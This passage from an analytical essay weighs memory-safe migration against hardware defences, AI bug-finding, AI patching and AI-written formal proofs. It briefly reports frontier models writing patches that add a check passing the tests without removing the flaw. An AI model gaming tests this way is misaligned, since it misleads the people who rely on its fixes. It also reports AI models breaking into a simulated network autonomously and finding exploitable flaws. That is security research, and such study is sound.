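Attackers can also try to learn the tags. According to 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*, TikTag, an attack published in 2024 by researchers from Seoul National University and Samsung, reveals tags through side effects of a processor guessing ahead. Protection also depends on the checking mode. Google's Pixel phones check tags asynchronously in the kernel, according to Jamf's *MTE as a microscope*. This is faster, but the processor doesn't stop the program immediately when a tag doesn't match.

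Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the company's MIE system, which combines a revised form of tagging with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart. MIE checks the tag before allowing each memory access and includes measures to keep the tags secret. Apple gave up chip area, processor speed and memory to build it, but reports minimal effect on performance. MIE comes with every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air and protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes by default, but makers of other apps have to opt in. Android uses tagging only selectively, while GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant, enables it more widely, according to *Experiments with Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025).

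Apple's attack team tried to rebuild real spyware exploit chains to work under Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), and failed even when it swapped in new flaws. Apple concedes that MIE misses some errors, such as an overflow from one field to another within a single block, because both fields share the same tag. Apple was testing its own product, though its team had five years to attack it.

Calif, a security company, used Mythos Preview to find two flaws in Apple's macOS on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with an M5 chip and MIE enabled in the kernel. The model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past MIE took human expertise. Apple has since fixed both flaws. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) describes MIE as a mesh of overlapping filters that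 block many kinds of vulnerability. An attacker with enough flaws to choose from can look for a pair that gets through the filters.

Safe Rust allows neither Calif's first flaw, which let an attacker read kernel memory that the code had never filled in, nor the second, which made the kernel treat one kind of object as another.

### CHERI and Fil-C

CHERI, the processor design that Davis recommends after the FreeBSD flaw, replaces each pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that contains the address, the bounds of the object and what the program may do with the object. The processor blocks any access outside those bounds, and a program can't make a valid capability out of an ordinary number. The protection doesn't rely on secrets such as tags, so an attacker gains nothing by guessing repeatedly. CHERIoT, a version for small devices, also reliably blocks use after free.

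CHERI is therefore a hard barrier for existing C and C++ code, but hardly anyone can buy it yet. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of the company that makes the chip, announced the first CHERIoT chip in March. It runs at up to 250 MHz, which is enough for a sensor or a controller but not a phone. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that adoption is concentrated in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, held back by a shortage of production chips, gaps in certification and limited commercial demand. The alliance promotes CHERI, so it has no reason to understate progress. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research*, published by the British government, finds that private companies have relatively little incentive to push for CHERI in a chip design. Standards may help by letting buyers specify CHERI in contracts.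 University of Cambridge researchers are working on a standard for RISC-V, an open processor design, and on a European standard that would define levels of memory safety.

Fil-C, a C and C++ compiler written by Filip Pizlo, gets a similar result on ordinary processors by checking every memory access and adding a garbage collector to handle dangling pointers. The project promises complete memory safety with no equivalent of Rust's `unsafe`. The Python interpreter and OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, both run when compiled with it.

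Fil-C's main drawback is that it slows programs down. Chugh (2026) puts the slowdown at roughly 1.5 times in good cases and 4 times in bad ones, so a busy service that now needs ten servers might need between 15 and 40. The slowdown can disappear for programs that spend most of their time waiting. LWN tried the command shell Bash and noticed no difference, though it pointed out that Bash is nearly a best case. Code compiled with Fil-C doesn't work with code from other compilers, so a user has to recompile every C and C++ library the program depends on. LWN also found that Fil-C couldn't be combined with Rust in one program, which rules it out for projects like Android that are replacing C++ gradually.

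### Checked libraries and safety profiles

C++ programs often store lists in containers from the language's standard library, and a hardened version of the library checks that a program stays within a container's bounds when accessing it. Google uses such a library by default across its server systems. According to a company post quoted by Slashdot, this slowed its services by an average of 0.30 per cent, uncovered more than 1,000 bugs and disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers. According to wrocpp, few programs slowed down by more than 2 per cent. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) documents the work, which Google did partly with Apple.

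Each of these checks is a hard barrier where it applies, but together they only partly reduce a program's memory errors, because they don't cover raw pointers, plain C code such as FreeBSD's faulty routine, or use after free. An LLVM (2025) presentation calls use-after-free errors a huge source of crashes and exploits in C++, and notes that many proposed remedies slow programs down. If checked containers stopped half of a program's memory errors, an attacker could find as many as before by searching twice as much. The checks are still clearly worth adding, since they slow programs by only a third of a per cent. Google (2024) accepts in its post on retrofitting them that C++ "will not become fully memory-safe".

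Safety profiles, a proposal championed by C++'s creator, Bjarne Stroustrup, would go further than the hardened library. A programmer would select a profile for a file, and the compiler would reject or check whatever the profile forbids, such as arithmetic on pointers. The C++ standards committee included the hardened library in C++26 but left profiles out, so programmers can't yet rely on them across compilers. A profile for bounds looks achievable, but one for lifetimes is much harder because existing C++ code rarely states how long a pointer should remain valid, which is information that Rust's borrow checker needs.

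### The case against rewriting

Supporters of these defences argue that they protect code that nobody will ever rewrite. According to the British research, telecoms companies would probably find recompiling for CHERI less work than moving to Rust. Chugh says rewriting works but takes years for each code base, during which the old C stays exposed.

Their better argument is about programs that mix languages. When Rust code calls a C library on a normal processor, they share memory, so an error in the library can corrupt the Rust part. SCI Semiconductor (2026), which makes the CHERIoT chip, therefore recommends using Rust and CHERI together. The company is selling a product, but the model supports its point, since 100,000 lines of leftover C were enough to give the attacker a 63 per cent chance. CHERI would also catch many mistakes in Rust's own unsafe code.

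This is a strong reason not to rewrite old code wholesale, but a weak reason to avoid Rust for new code, since Rust needs no special processor. Hardware defences also spread slowly, because customers have to replace their devices to get them. A software update can't add CHERI or memory tagging to a router already in use, but it can replace the router's packet parser with one written in Rust.

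## What attackers can still use in memory-safe software

A router with a packet parser written in Rust may still have a login page that lets anyone in. Premise 4 is that attackers cannot simply switch to flaws like that once memory errors are gone, but they still have many options. Some memory errors survive in unsafe code and in Rust's own compiler and libraries, logic bugs occur in every language, and a stolen password works no matter how well the software is written.

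### Mistakes in unsafe code

Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in an unsafe operation in a virtual machine monitor. These monitors need unsafe operations because they exchange data with hardware through raw memory addresses. According to Carlini and colleagues, a customer who controlled one virtual machine could use the flaw to write into the monitor's memory. The customer could easily crash the host this way and might also be able to use the flaw in an exploit chain, though the model did not build a working exploit.

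The Linux kernel project issued its first CVE for Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, in December 2025. The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that passes messages between programs on Android. Binder keeps some records in linked lists, where each item holds pointers to its neighbours, and it used an unsafe operation to remove an item. In a comment above that line, the programmer reasoned that the operation was safe because an item was always either in its owner's list or in no list.

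Another function broke that rule. It moved all the items into a temporary list, released the lock that kept other threads out, and then went through the list one item at a time. If a second thread removed an item at the same moment, the two threads would corrupt each other's pointers, which was known to cause a crash.

The function that broke the rule was safe code, so a reviewer who read only the unsafe line and its comment would probably have found the reasoning convincing. Confining unsafe code to a few places makes review easier, but the reviewer still has to read the safe code around it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, pointed out that the kernel project issued 159 CVEs for C code on the same day. This comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because the kernel contains far more C.

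Attackers can search for such mistakes automatically, and they don't need AI to do it. In 2021 researchers at Georgia Tech presented Rudra, a tool that scanned 43,000 Rust packages for a few known kinds of error and found 264 memory errors that nobody had reported:

43,000 ÷ 264 ≈ 163 packages for each error

Two of them were in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses.

### Soundness bugs in Rust itself

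Yechan Bae, who worked on Rudra, has since used AI to look for bugs in the standard library again. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI-powered scanner called Hyenas. Some of them let a program with no unsafe code of its own misuse memory, because much of the standard library consists of safe functions built on unsafe code. Bae sorts the errors into three patterns of misplaced trust, which made-up cases can illustrate.

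One mistake that attackers can still use in Rust software is trusting other code not to panic. Suppose a library function copies an item out of a list and leaves the original in place while it calls a function the programmer supplied. If the supplied function panics, Rust's clean-up code runs on the half-finished list and may free the same item twice.

Another mistake is to assume that the programmer's code is correct. If a sequence reports that it contains ten items, a library might make room for ten and skip the bounds check to save time. If the sequence then produces eleven, the last one is written outside the memory set aside for them.

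In the remaining pattern, the library trusts the underlying system. For example, it might use a length from the operating system without checking that the length makes sense.

Bae considers the first two patterns familiar but still hard to avoid. That should worry anyone who expects careful review to catch the remaining bugs, since the standard library's developers are among the most experienced Rust programmers. Bae still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping.

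The compiler has soundness bugs too. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported one that had gone unnoticed since April 2019, when the Rust project changed how the compiler determines how long a reference lasts. According to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, and the model produced several dozen counterexamples. One is a five-line program that takes a reference to an element in a list of lists, but the calculation of the element's position discards the inner list and frees the value stored there. The borrow checker doesn't connect the two steps, so the program has a reference to freed memory.

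An even older bug came to light in October. It lets a program store a short-lived reference where only long-lived data should go, and clean-up code then uses the reference after the data it points to is gone. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, reports that the Rust project thinks exploiting it would take deliberately malicious code.

According to Faisal, around 178 similar soundness issues remain open. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a page of development goals unrelated to Google's security team of the same name, says this is because simple fixes would also make the compiler reject various patterns in existing safe code.

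A soundness bug means that the compiler would accept a certain kind of dangerous program, but such a program may not exist. To exploit the seven-year-old bug, an attacker would have to find a product whose source code frees a list while calculating a position in it, and would then need some control over what the program stored in the freed memory. Attackers normally send data to a program that somebody else wrote, and data such as a malformed image can't change the program's source code. Anthropic therefore describes its finds as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense.

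This reasoning fails where attackers can supply code. Linux can load small programs into its kernel through a system called eBPF, and a verifier checks each one before it runs. Faisal reports that Anthropic used the same proof technique to find more than 100 soundness bugs in that verifier. An attacker who is allowed to load eBPF programs can write one that the verifier wrongly accepts, so these bugs are much closer to vulnerabilities, although many Linux systems let only administrators load such programs. A company that ran strangers' Rust code and relied on the compiler to keep it harmless would have the same problem.

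The distinction also affects how to read CVE counts. If a C library crashes because a program passed it a bad pointer, programmers usually blame the program. But they blame a Rust library if any use of its safe functions could corrupt memory, even if no program has ever used them that way. A Rust library with several CVEs may therefore never have exposed any user. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) warns against comparing the two languages' CVE counts for this kind of reason.

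### Logic bugs

Rust's compiler checks how a program uses memory, not whether the program's rules make sense. As Kobzol notes, a programmer working in any language can forget to restrict the administrators' page to administrators.

Carlini and colleagues found many such errors with Mythos Preview. Some let a stranger become an administrator, log in to an account without the password or two-factor code, or delete data remotely. The model also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, including errors that would let an attacker decrypt private traffic or forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Code that checks the signature on a certificate but not the name would accept a valid certificate from the wrong site, even if every memory access were safe.

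Carlini and colleagues also found injection flaws, which they compare to memory corruption because in both cases the attacker's data runs as code. An attacker can often test for these flaws automatically. If someone types a "wait ten seconds" command into a search box and the page takes ten seconds longer to load, the server has probably run the command.

A tester needs an oracle to confirm most other logic bugs, meaning a test that distinguishes right behaviour from wrong in that program. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, builds one by adding small patches to the program. Browsers are supposed to process each website in a separate compartment, so the patches check that data from one site never appears in another's. A fuzzer using these checks found four bugs in Chrome and Firefox. But someone first had to know the rule and write the patches, and those patches would not help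 test a different kind of program, such as payroll software.

AI can sometimes infer from code and its documentation how a program should behave. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran an agent on more than 100 popular Python packages. The agent read function names and comments, guessed properties that should always hold, and generated inputs to look for violations. For example, it found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative random numbers from a distribution that should never produce them.

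The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers checked 50 of them and judged 56 per cent to be real bugs, though not necessarily security flaws. When they had the model rank its own reports, 86 per cent of the top-scoring ones were real. By comparison, the memory errors that Anthropic reported to Mozilla were all real. One of the agent's mistaken reports was about a function that calculates the date of Easter and sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers explained that the function was intentionally using a different calendar.

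That work used models from 2025. In July 2026, WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* described a search of the company's own code that found serious flaws its tools and human reviewers had missed. WorkOS, which sells login software, estimates that an experienced researcher would normally need days to find such flaws. The company fixed them and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Its summary doesn't include the number of false alarms it discarded, but the result is roughly what one would expect from the progress in controlled tests.

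### Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs

Anthropic's December study measured how well AI finds logic bugs with and without being given the rule. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers chose 21 bugs made public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in two compression libraries. Image-png is written in Rust, a memory-safe language, which did not prevent those eight bugs.

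The model Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix. It had three runs for each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

The team compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies possible bugs and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show step by step that the code always does what it should, and a step it can't prove points to a bug. The third method was a fuzzer that worked with the model's help. The fourth, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and calculates which values would lead the program to a particular result.

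| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when researchers supplied the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

In the second column, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, then used symbolic execution, which confirmed only two of them. The older techniques seem to have hindered the model.

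The large gap between the columns for the two best methods suggests that the model mainly struggled to work out what the program was supposed to do. Once it had the rule, it found nearly every violation. This matters for security because some rules are much easier to guess than others. Working out what SQLite should return for an unusual query takes specialist knowledge, but everyone knows that a login page should reject people without a password. The blind score may therefore understate how well the same model would find login flaws, though the test included none.

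Newer models found many more of the bugs. With code review and no rule supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The first two models date from the autumn of 2025, so the share found rose from 5 to 71 per cent in little more than a year.

Newer models' training data might also cover more of these bugs. Anthropic tried to check this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Previously unreported bugs are better evidence because they are less likely to have been in the training data. According to Faisal, the runs found 316 further bugs, of which 127 were new and 189 were already fixed or known. Code review also found a flaw in macOS that gave an attacker extra privileges, and one in Caliptra, an open-source security design for chips, that could have let a compromised component run unverified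 firmware.

### Passwords, settings and poisoned packages

In most of the ordinary break-ins in Verizon's data, attackers got in without exploiting a vulnerability. Anyone on the internet can still log in to a gateway written in bug-free Rust if its owner keeps the default password.

Software can also ship with an attacker's code in it. Rust programmers download packages from the public registry crates.io, and a typical program includes dozens that its programmers have never read. *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* ("Attack on the Rust package arrayref"), a 2026 news item on the Russian site linux.org.ru, gives the Rust security team's account of one attack. On 20 August 2026, the team learned that a package called `proc-macro1` was malicious. Someone had published a new version of `arrayref`, a widely used package, that pulled in `proc-macro1`, and had marked recent good versions as withdrawn.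 They had done the same to two more packages by the same author.

The malicious package downloaded malware through its build script, a program that runs on the developer's computer during compilation. The attack didn't need a memory error, because the developer's tools ran the script as they would any other package's. The security team thinks the attackers had compromised the computer or credentials of `arrayref`'s author. The team removed the malicious versions and restored the good ones.

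For an attacker who can slip code into a package, a build script is simpler to use than a soundness bug and gives the attacker more. A soundness bug could in principle hide a memory error in innocent-looking safe code, which might fool a reviewer who searches only for `unsafe`. *Does Safe == Secure?*, a study of vulnerabilities in safe Rust, counts misused dependencies and configurations among the main categories and associates them with a rise in denial of service and cryptographic failures.

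AI attackers can now combine such weaknesses across a whole network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test on a simulated company network. AISI gave the network strong security controls and, unlike in its April test, planted no route for an attacker to find. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

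The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An alert team might have noticed an intrusion that lasted five hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Nobody had planted a route, which is the important detail for premise 4. An attacker that can find its own way through a network can try passwords, permissions and settings as well as software flaws, so it still has other options when one kind of flaw is removed. The success rate doesn't show how often memory-safe software would have stopped the attacker. After the April test, AISI recommended regular updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging, all of which an organisation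 can adopt whatever programming languages its suppliers use.

Real products are still harder than the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

### Can attackers simply switch?

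One argument against migrating to memory-safe languages is that an attacker needs only one way in. If AI makes every kind of flaw easy to find, removing memory errors would only change which flaw the attacker uses, and the money spent on migration would buy very little protection.

Android's figures offer a partial test. Between 2019 and the 2024 projection, the yearly number of memory errors fell by 187, from 223 to 36, while the estimated number of other flaws rose by about 44, from 70 to 114:

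44 ÷ 187 ≈ 0.24

Researchers reported about one additional flaw of another kind for every four memory errors that disappeared. If they had switched entirely to other kinds of flaws, the total would have stayed the same, but it fell by nearly half. Attackers may have behaved differently, and this was before AI could find logic bugs well.

Defenders of migration to memory-safe languages argue that logic bugs are specific to each program, are harder to confirm than memory-safety bugs, and often give an attacker less control.

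The argument that the remaining flaws are specific to each program is weakening fastest. Overwriting a return address works in much the same way in any C program, whereas a login bypass depends on how one company wrote its login. This difference protected many products when an expert needed days to study each one. An AI agent can study thousands of products at once, so it doesn't matter much to the attacker that the lessons from one are useless for the next.

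The difficulty of confirming bugs also protects software less than it used to, as the rise from one bug to 15 shows. Confirmation was always harder for defenders than for attackers. A researcher who sends a maintainer ten false reports loses their goodwill, but an attacker with a copy of the product can try ten supposed login bypasses and keep the one that works. Some protection will remain where the rule isn't in the code or the manual, as with the date of Easter.

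How much control an attacker gains depends more on the flaw than on the attacker's skill. If a phone's image decoder is written in safe Rust and misreads a file, it may show the wrong picture, use too much memory or crash. A more capable AI model can't turn that into control of the phone unless it also finds a mistake in unsafe code or a soundness bug that the decoder triggers. Better models may build longer chains from weak flaws, which could weaken memory safety as a defense, but it should last much longer than the other defenses.

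It doesn't hold for every product, though. A login bypass on an office gateway can make the attacker an administrator, and command injection can run any program the server can run. A rough calculation of how much this matters uses the formula from the earlier search table, with invented averages for the number of flaws an attacker finds. The last column is based on a hypothetical threefold increase in the logic bugs AI finds, the same improvement as from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's test.

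| Product | Usable memory errors found | Usable logic bugs found | Chance of a way in before migration | After migration | After migration, with three times the logic bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 14% |
| Office gateway | 1 | 1 | 86% | 63% | 95% |

Migration protects the decoder well even against the stronger model. It helps the gateway moderately at first and hardly at all later, since the stronger model would have had a 98 per cent chance of success without migration. Premise 4 therefore seems sound for code that only decodes, parses or moves data, but doubtful for code that controls who may do what. Spyware companies look for flaws in the first kind, which is common in phones and browsers, while ransomware gangs mostly attack the second.

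Software makers have an advantage in finding logic bugs because they can write down the rules their product should follow, while an attacker usually has to guess them. Mythos 5 found at most 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to guess the rule, and 20 or 21 when it was given the rule. Software makers can also have AI prove that code obeys a rule. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs for security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A router maker could give an agent the rule that only an administrator may change the settings, and have it look for violations before the router goes on sale.

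## Old C and C++ code: patch it, prove it or translate it

Premise 5 is that migration can reach enough code in time. A company can start writing new code in Rust right away, so the doubt is about the C and C++ code it already runs. It can keep patching that code, prove that it has no memory errors, or translate it into a memory-safe language. Until recently, most software makers could afford only patching.

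### How much critical code is memory-unsafe

The best public count of memory-unsafe code in critical open-source software is more than two years old. *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), by CISA and its partner agencies, covers 172 projects that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, lists as critical. Of these, 90 (52 per cent) contain code in memory-unsafe languages. Across all 172, such languages account for 173.6 million of the 314.8 million lines of code (55 per cent).

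The unsafe code is concentrated in a few very large programs. The median project had only 25 unsafe lines, but in four of the ten largest, more than 94 per cent of the code was unsafe. Two of the five largest entries, kvm and linux-yocto-contrib, are versions of the Linux kernel, which the study also counts separately. If each has about 24 million unsafe lines out of 25 million, leaving out the repeats gives:

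(173.6 − 48) ÷ (314.8 − 50) ≈ 47 per cent

Other choices made the count too low. CISA treated all Rust as safe, including code in unsafe blocks, and its list of unsafe languages left out Zig, which also leaves memory safety largely to the programmer. The agencies also checked the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages, and all three relied on components written in unsafe ones.

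No newer count of this kind seems to exist. The amount of safe code is growing, but new Rust doesn't remove any old C. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) quotes a report that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust of their own by October as in the previous nine years combined.

### Old flaws and the advice to start with new code

Google said in 2024 that it would focus mainly on preventing new vulnerabilities. By then, its free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had helped find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects. Google's policy of leaving most old code alone relies on the decay model, in which vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages. But AI has since found flaws that had survived for decades, so some kinds of flaw may hardly become rarer at all.

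Suppose that a batch of new C++ contains 100 flaws that people find at the usual rate, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, and another 50 that only AI can find. The 50 is invented. Before anyone searches with AI, the batch contains:

when new: 100 + 50 = 150 flaws

after 5 years: 100 × 0.135 + 50 ≈ 64 flaws

after 20 years: 100 × 0.0003 + 50 ≈ 50 flaws

The new code has about 2.4 times as many flaws as the five-year-old code and three times as many as the 20-year-old code. The original model implies ratios of 7.4 and about 3,000. New code still deserves to come first, but 20-year-old code is far from free of flaws.

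This also lowers the earlier estimate that an hour writing new code in Rust prevents 42 times as many flaws as an hour rewriting old code. With a ratio of 2.4 instead of 7, the advantage falls to about 14 times. If AI also cut the rewrite from 12,000 hours to 2,000, the same as the extra time for new code, the advantage would be only 2.4 times. Google's order of priorities would still hold, but the case for ignoring old code would be much weaker.

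Using AI to search for flaws can also make old code safer sooner. If defenders found flaws five times as fast, the average flaw's lifetime would drop from 2.5 years to six months, and old code would improve as much in one year as it used to in five. That only works if someone fixes the flaws and customers install the fixes.

### The objection that AI will fix everything

A sceptic could argue that migration is now unnecessary. If AI can find and fix nearly every memory error in a C program, the program will be about as safe as a Rust version, without the cost of a rewrite.

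The invented product from the decay model, whose programmers add 100 memory errors a year, shows how far this could go. At the old search rate, 203 flaws remain at the end of each year. If AI raises the share found in a year from 33 to 80 per cent, the stock eventually settles at 125 before each year's search:

125 × 0.80 = 100 found, leaving 25

That is an eightfold improvement without any Rust. But the company still has 100 flaws to fix every year, and about 25 always remain for attackers to exploit. If it also writes all its new code in a safe language, the 203 flaws fall to 41 after one year, 8 after two and fewer than 2 after three. So even with very good AI search, there is still a reason to write new code in a safe language. AI search does much more to weaken the case for rewriting old code, provided that people fix the flaws it finds.

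### Anthropic's ledger of fixes

Public evidence suggests that fixes lag far behind discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Anthropic's public record of flaws its models have found in open-source software. In early November, the record listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck points out that it had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while total findings had risen by nearly 12,000 to 37,966.

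The figure of 217 is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's separate dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the same dashboard showed 421 in September. Maintainers had therefore patched about 208 in eight weeks, far more than 15. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by November, so at that pace the rest would take:

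(5,087 − 629) ÷ 26 a week ≈ 171 weeks, or more than three years

Some of those reports don't need a fix. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 reports to projects that had agreed to receive them without prior human review. But even if half of the 5,087 need no fix, fixing the rest would take about 74 weeks. Anthropic has many thousands more findings that it hasn't reported yet, and it describes human review as the step that limits how fast it can report them.

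Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Some of those people have probably fixed what they found, but the ledger doesn't count those repairs as fixes.

Better reports might help. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search, says his staff check every finding and attach evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. By his account, they have reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference, because his average of 8 is close to Anthropic's 7.5. The quality of the reports might, though the projects may also have had more time or more staff.

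### Patches that don't fix the flaw

If people are the bottleneck, AI could write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in mid-2026 for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, giving ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complex flaws to patch. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they gave the models, and whether a model had one attempt or could revise its patch after a check. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did.

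Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers conclude that highly automated patching was more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original. They chose hard flaws, and stronger models have come out since, so the result probably understates what AI can do in December. A missing bounds check like FreeBSD's is also much easier to fix than most of these flaws.

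Large companies cope better than volunteers, as the big monthly batches of fixes from Mozilla and Microsoft in 2026 show. Anthropic reports that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Microsoft expects its monthly number of patches to keep growing "for some time". There seems to be no public figure for how many known flaws Microsoft still has to fix, but its growing updates show that it can fix flaws quickly and is far from running out of them.

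### Devices that never get updates

A patch doesn't protect a device that nobody updates. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress, notes that critical infrastructure often runs on outdated software. Operators may avoid updates because they worry about compatibility or fear disturbing a system that works.

Under the decay model, these devices become easier to attack over time. Suppose a router leaves the factory with 100 flaws and never receives an update. If the average flaw lifetime is 2.5 years, researchers will have found about 86 of them after five years. The maker's source code is then much safer, but the router still has all 100 flaws, and attackers can read about most of them. With faster AI search, attackers can read about them sooner.

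A rewrite released later wouldn't help the router either, because it would have to be installed as an update. Memory-safe code protects such a device only if the device is sold with it. That is a strong reason to migrate products that customers rarely update. Migration can't protect the ones already installed, but their owners can replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

### What formal verification proves

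Formal verification can show that a program has no errors of a given kind, whereas testing can only fail to find any. It starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must never do. For a function that looks up a mark in a list of ten, the specification might be that it never reads outside the list, whatever position the caller requests. A proof covers every position by showing that the function returns an error if the position is below 0 or above 9, and otherwise reads from an address inside the list.

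Real proofs have far more cases than this, so programmers write them for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. If the assistant accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, Smith (2026) calls formal verification the gold standard for correct software, but says it was too expensive for almost everyone until now.

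Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published their attempt to change that in October 2026. They started with OSS-Fuzz, whose projects already had small test programs that pass a fuzzer's input to part of a library. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Software turned each test program into a specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it required the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
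2. A compiler turned the test program and the library into machine code for RISC-V processors.
3. Claude wrote a proof that the machine code met the specification for every input under 64 megabytes.
4. Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the proof.

Claude proved the property for 239 of these entry points in 123 libraries, with proofs totaling about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to review, but they don't need human review.

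Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof assistant will reject the proof if a patch closes only some of the paths to an overflow, which answers part of the objection about poor patches.

### How far the proofs reach

A proof about RISC-V machine code doesn't carry over to the same library on phones and PCs, which mostly use Arm and x86 processors. The C source is the same, but another compiler produces different instructions and could introduce its own errors. Claude would have to write new proofs for those processors and for each new release of the library.

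The limit of 64 megabytes is generous for an XML file or a photo, but some video files are bigger. The choice of entry points probably matters more, because there are only about two per library and some functions may lie outside the proofs. The proofs also don't cover a program that calls the library incorrectly, for example by passing it a pointer to memory the program has already freed.

A proof also depends on the software and hardware that run the code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language that version was written in. Anthropic and Theorem avoid some of this risk by proving facts about machine code, but they still rely on simplified models of the processor and Linux.

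The 239 proofs don't cover logic bugs either, since a login page can let everyone in without crashing. Someone has to write a fuller specification to rule those out. Claude did prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format. Few programs have such a standard, but AI may be able to write some of the missing specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, judged Claude's specifications arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of the problems in a benchmark, though only 81.3 per cent passed the benchmark's own test. Those problems come with a description of what the program should do, which the software on a ten-year-old router often lacks.

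Within these limits, a verified C library is at least as safe as one in Rust. The proofs also rule out crashes, while safe Rust may still panic on a strange input. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois sells formal verification, but for code that reads files, the October results support its argument. A company with a verified decoder has little reason to translate it into Rust.

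### Mechanical translation

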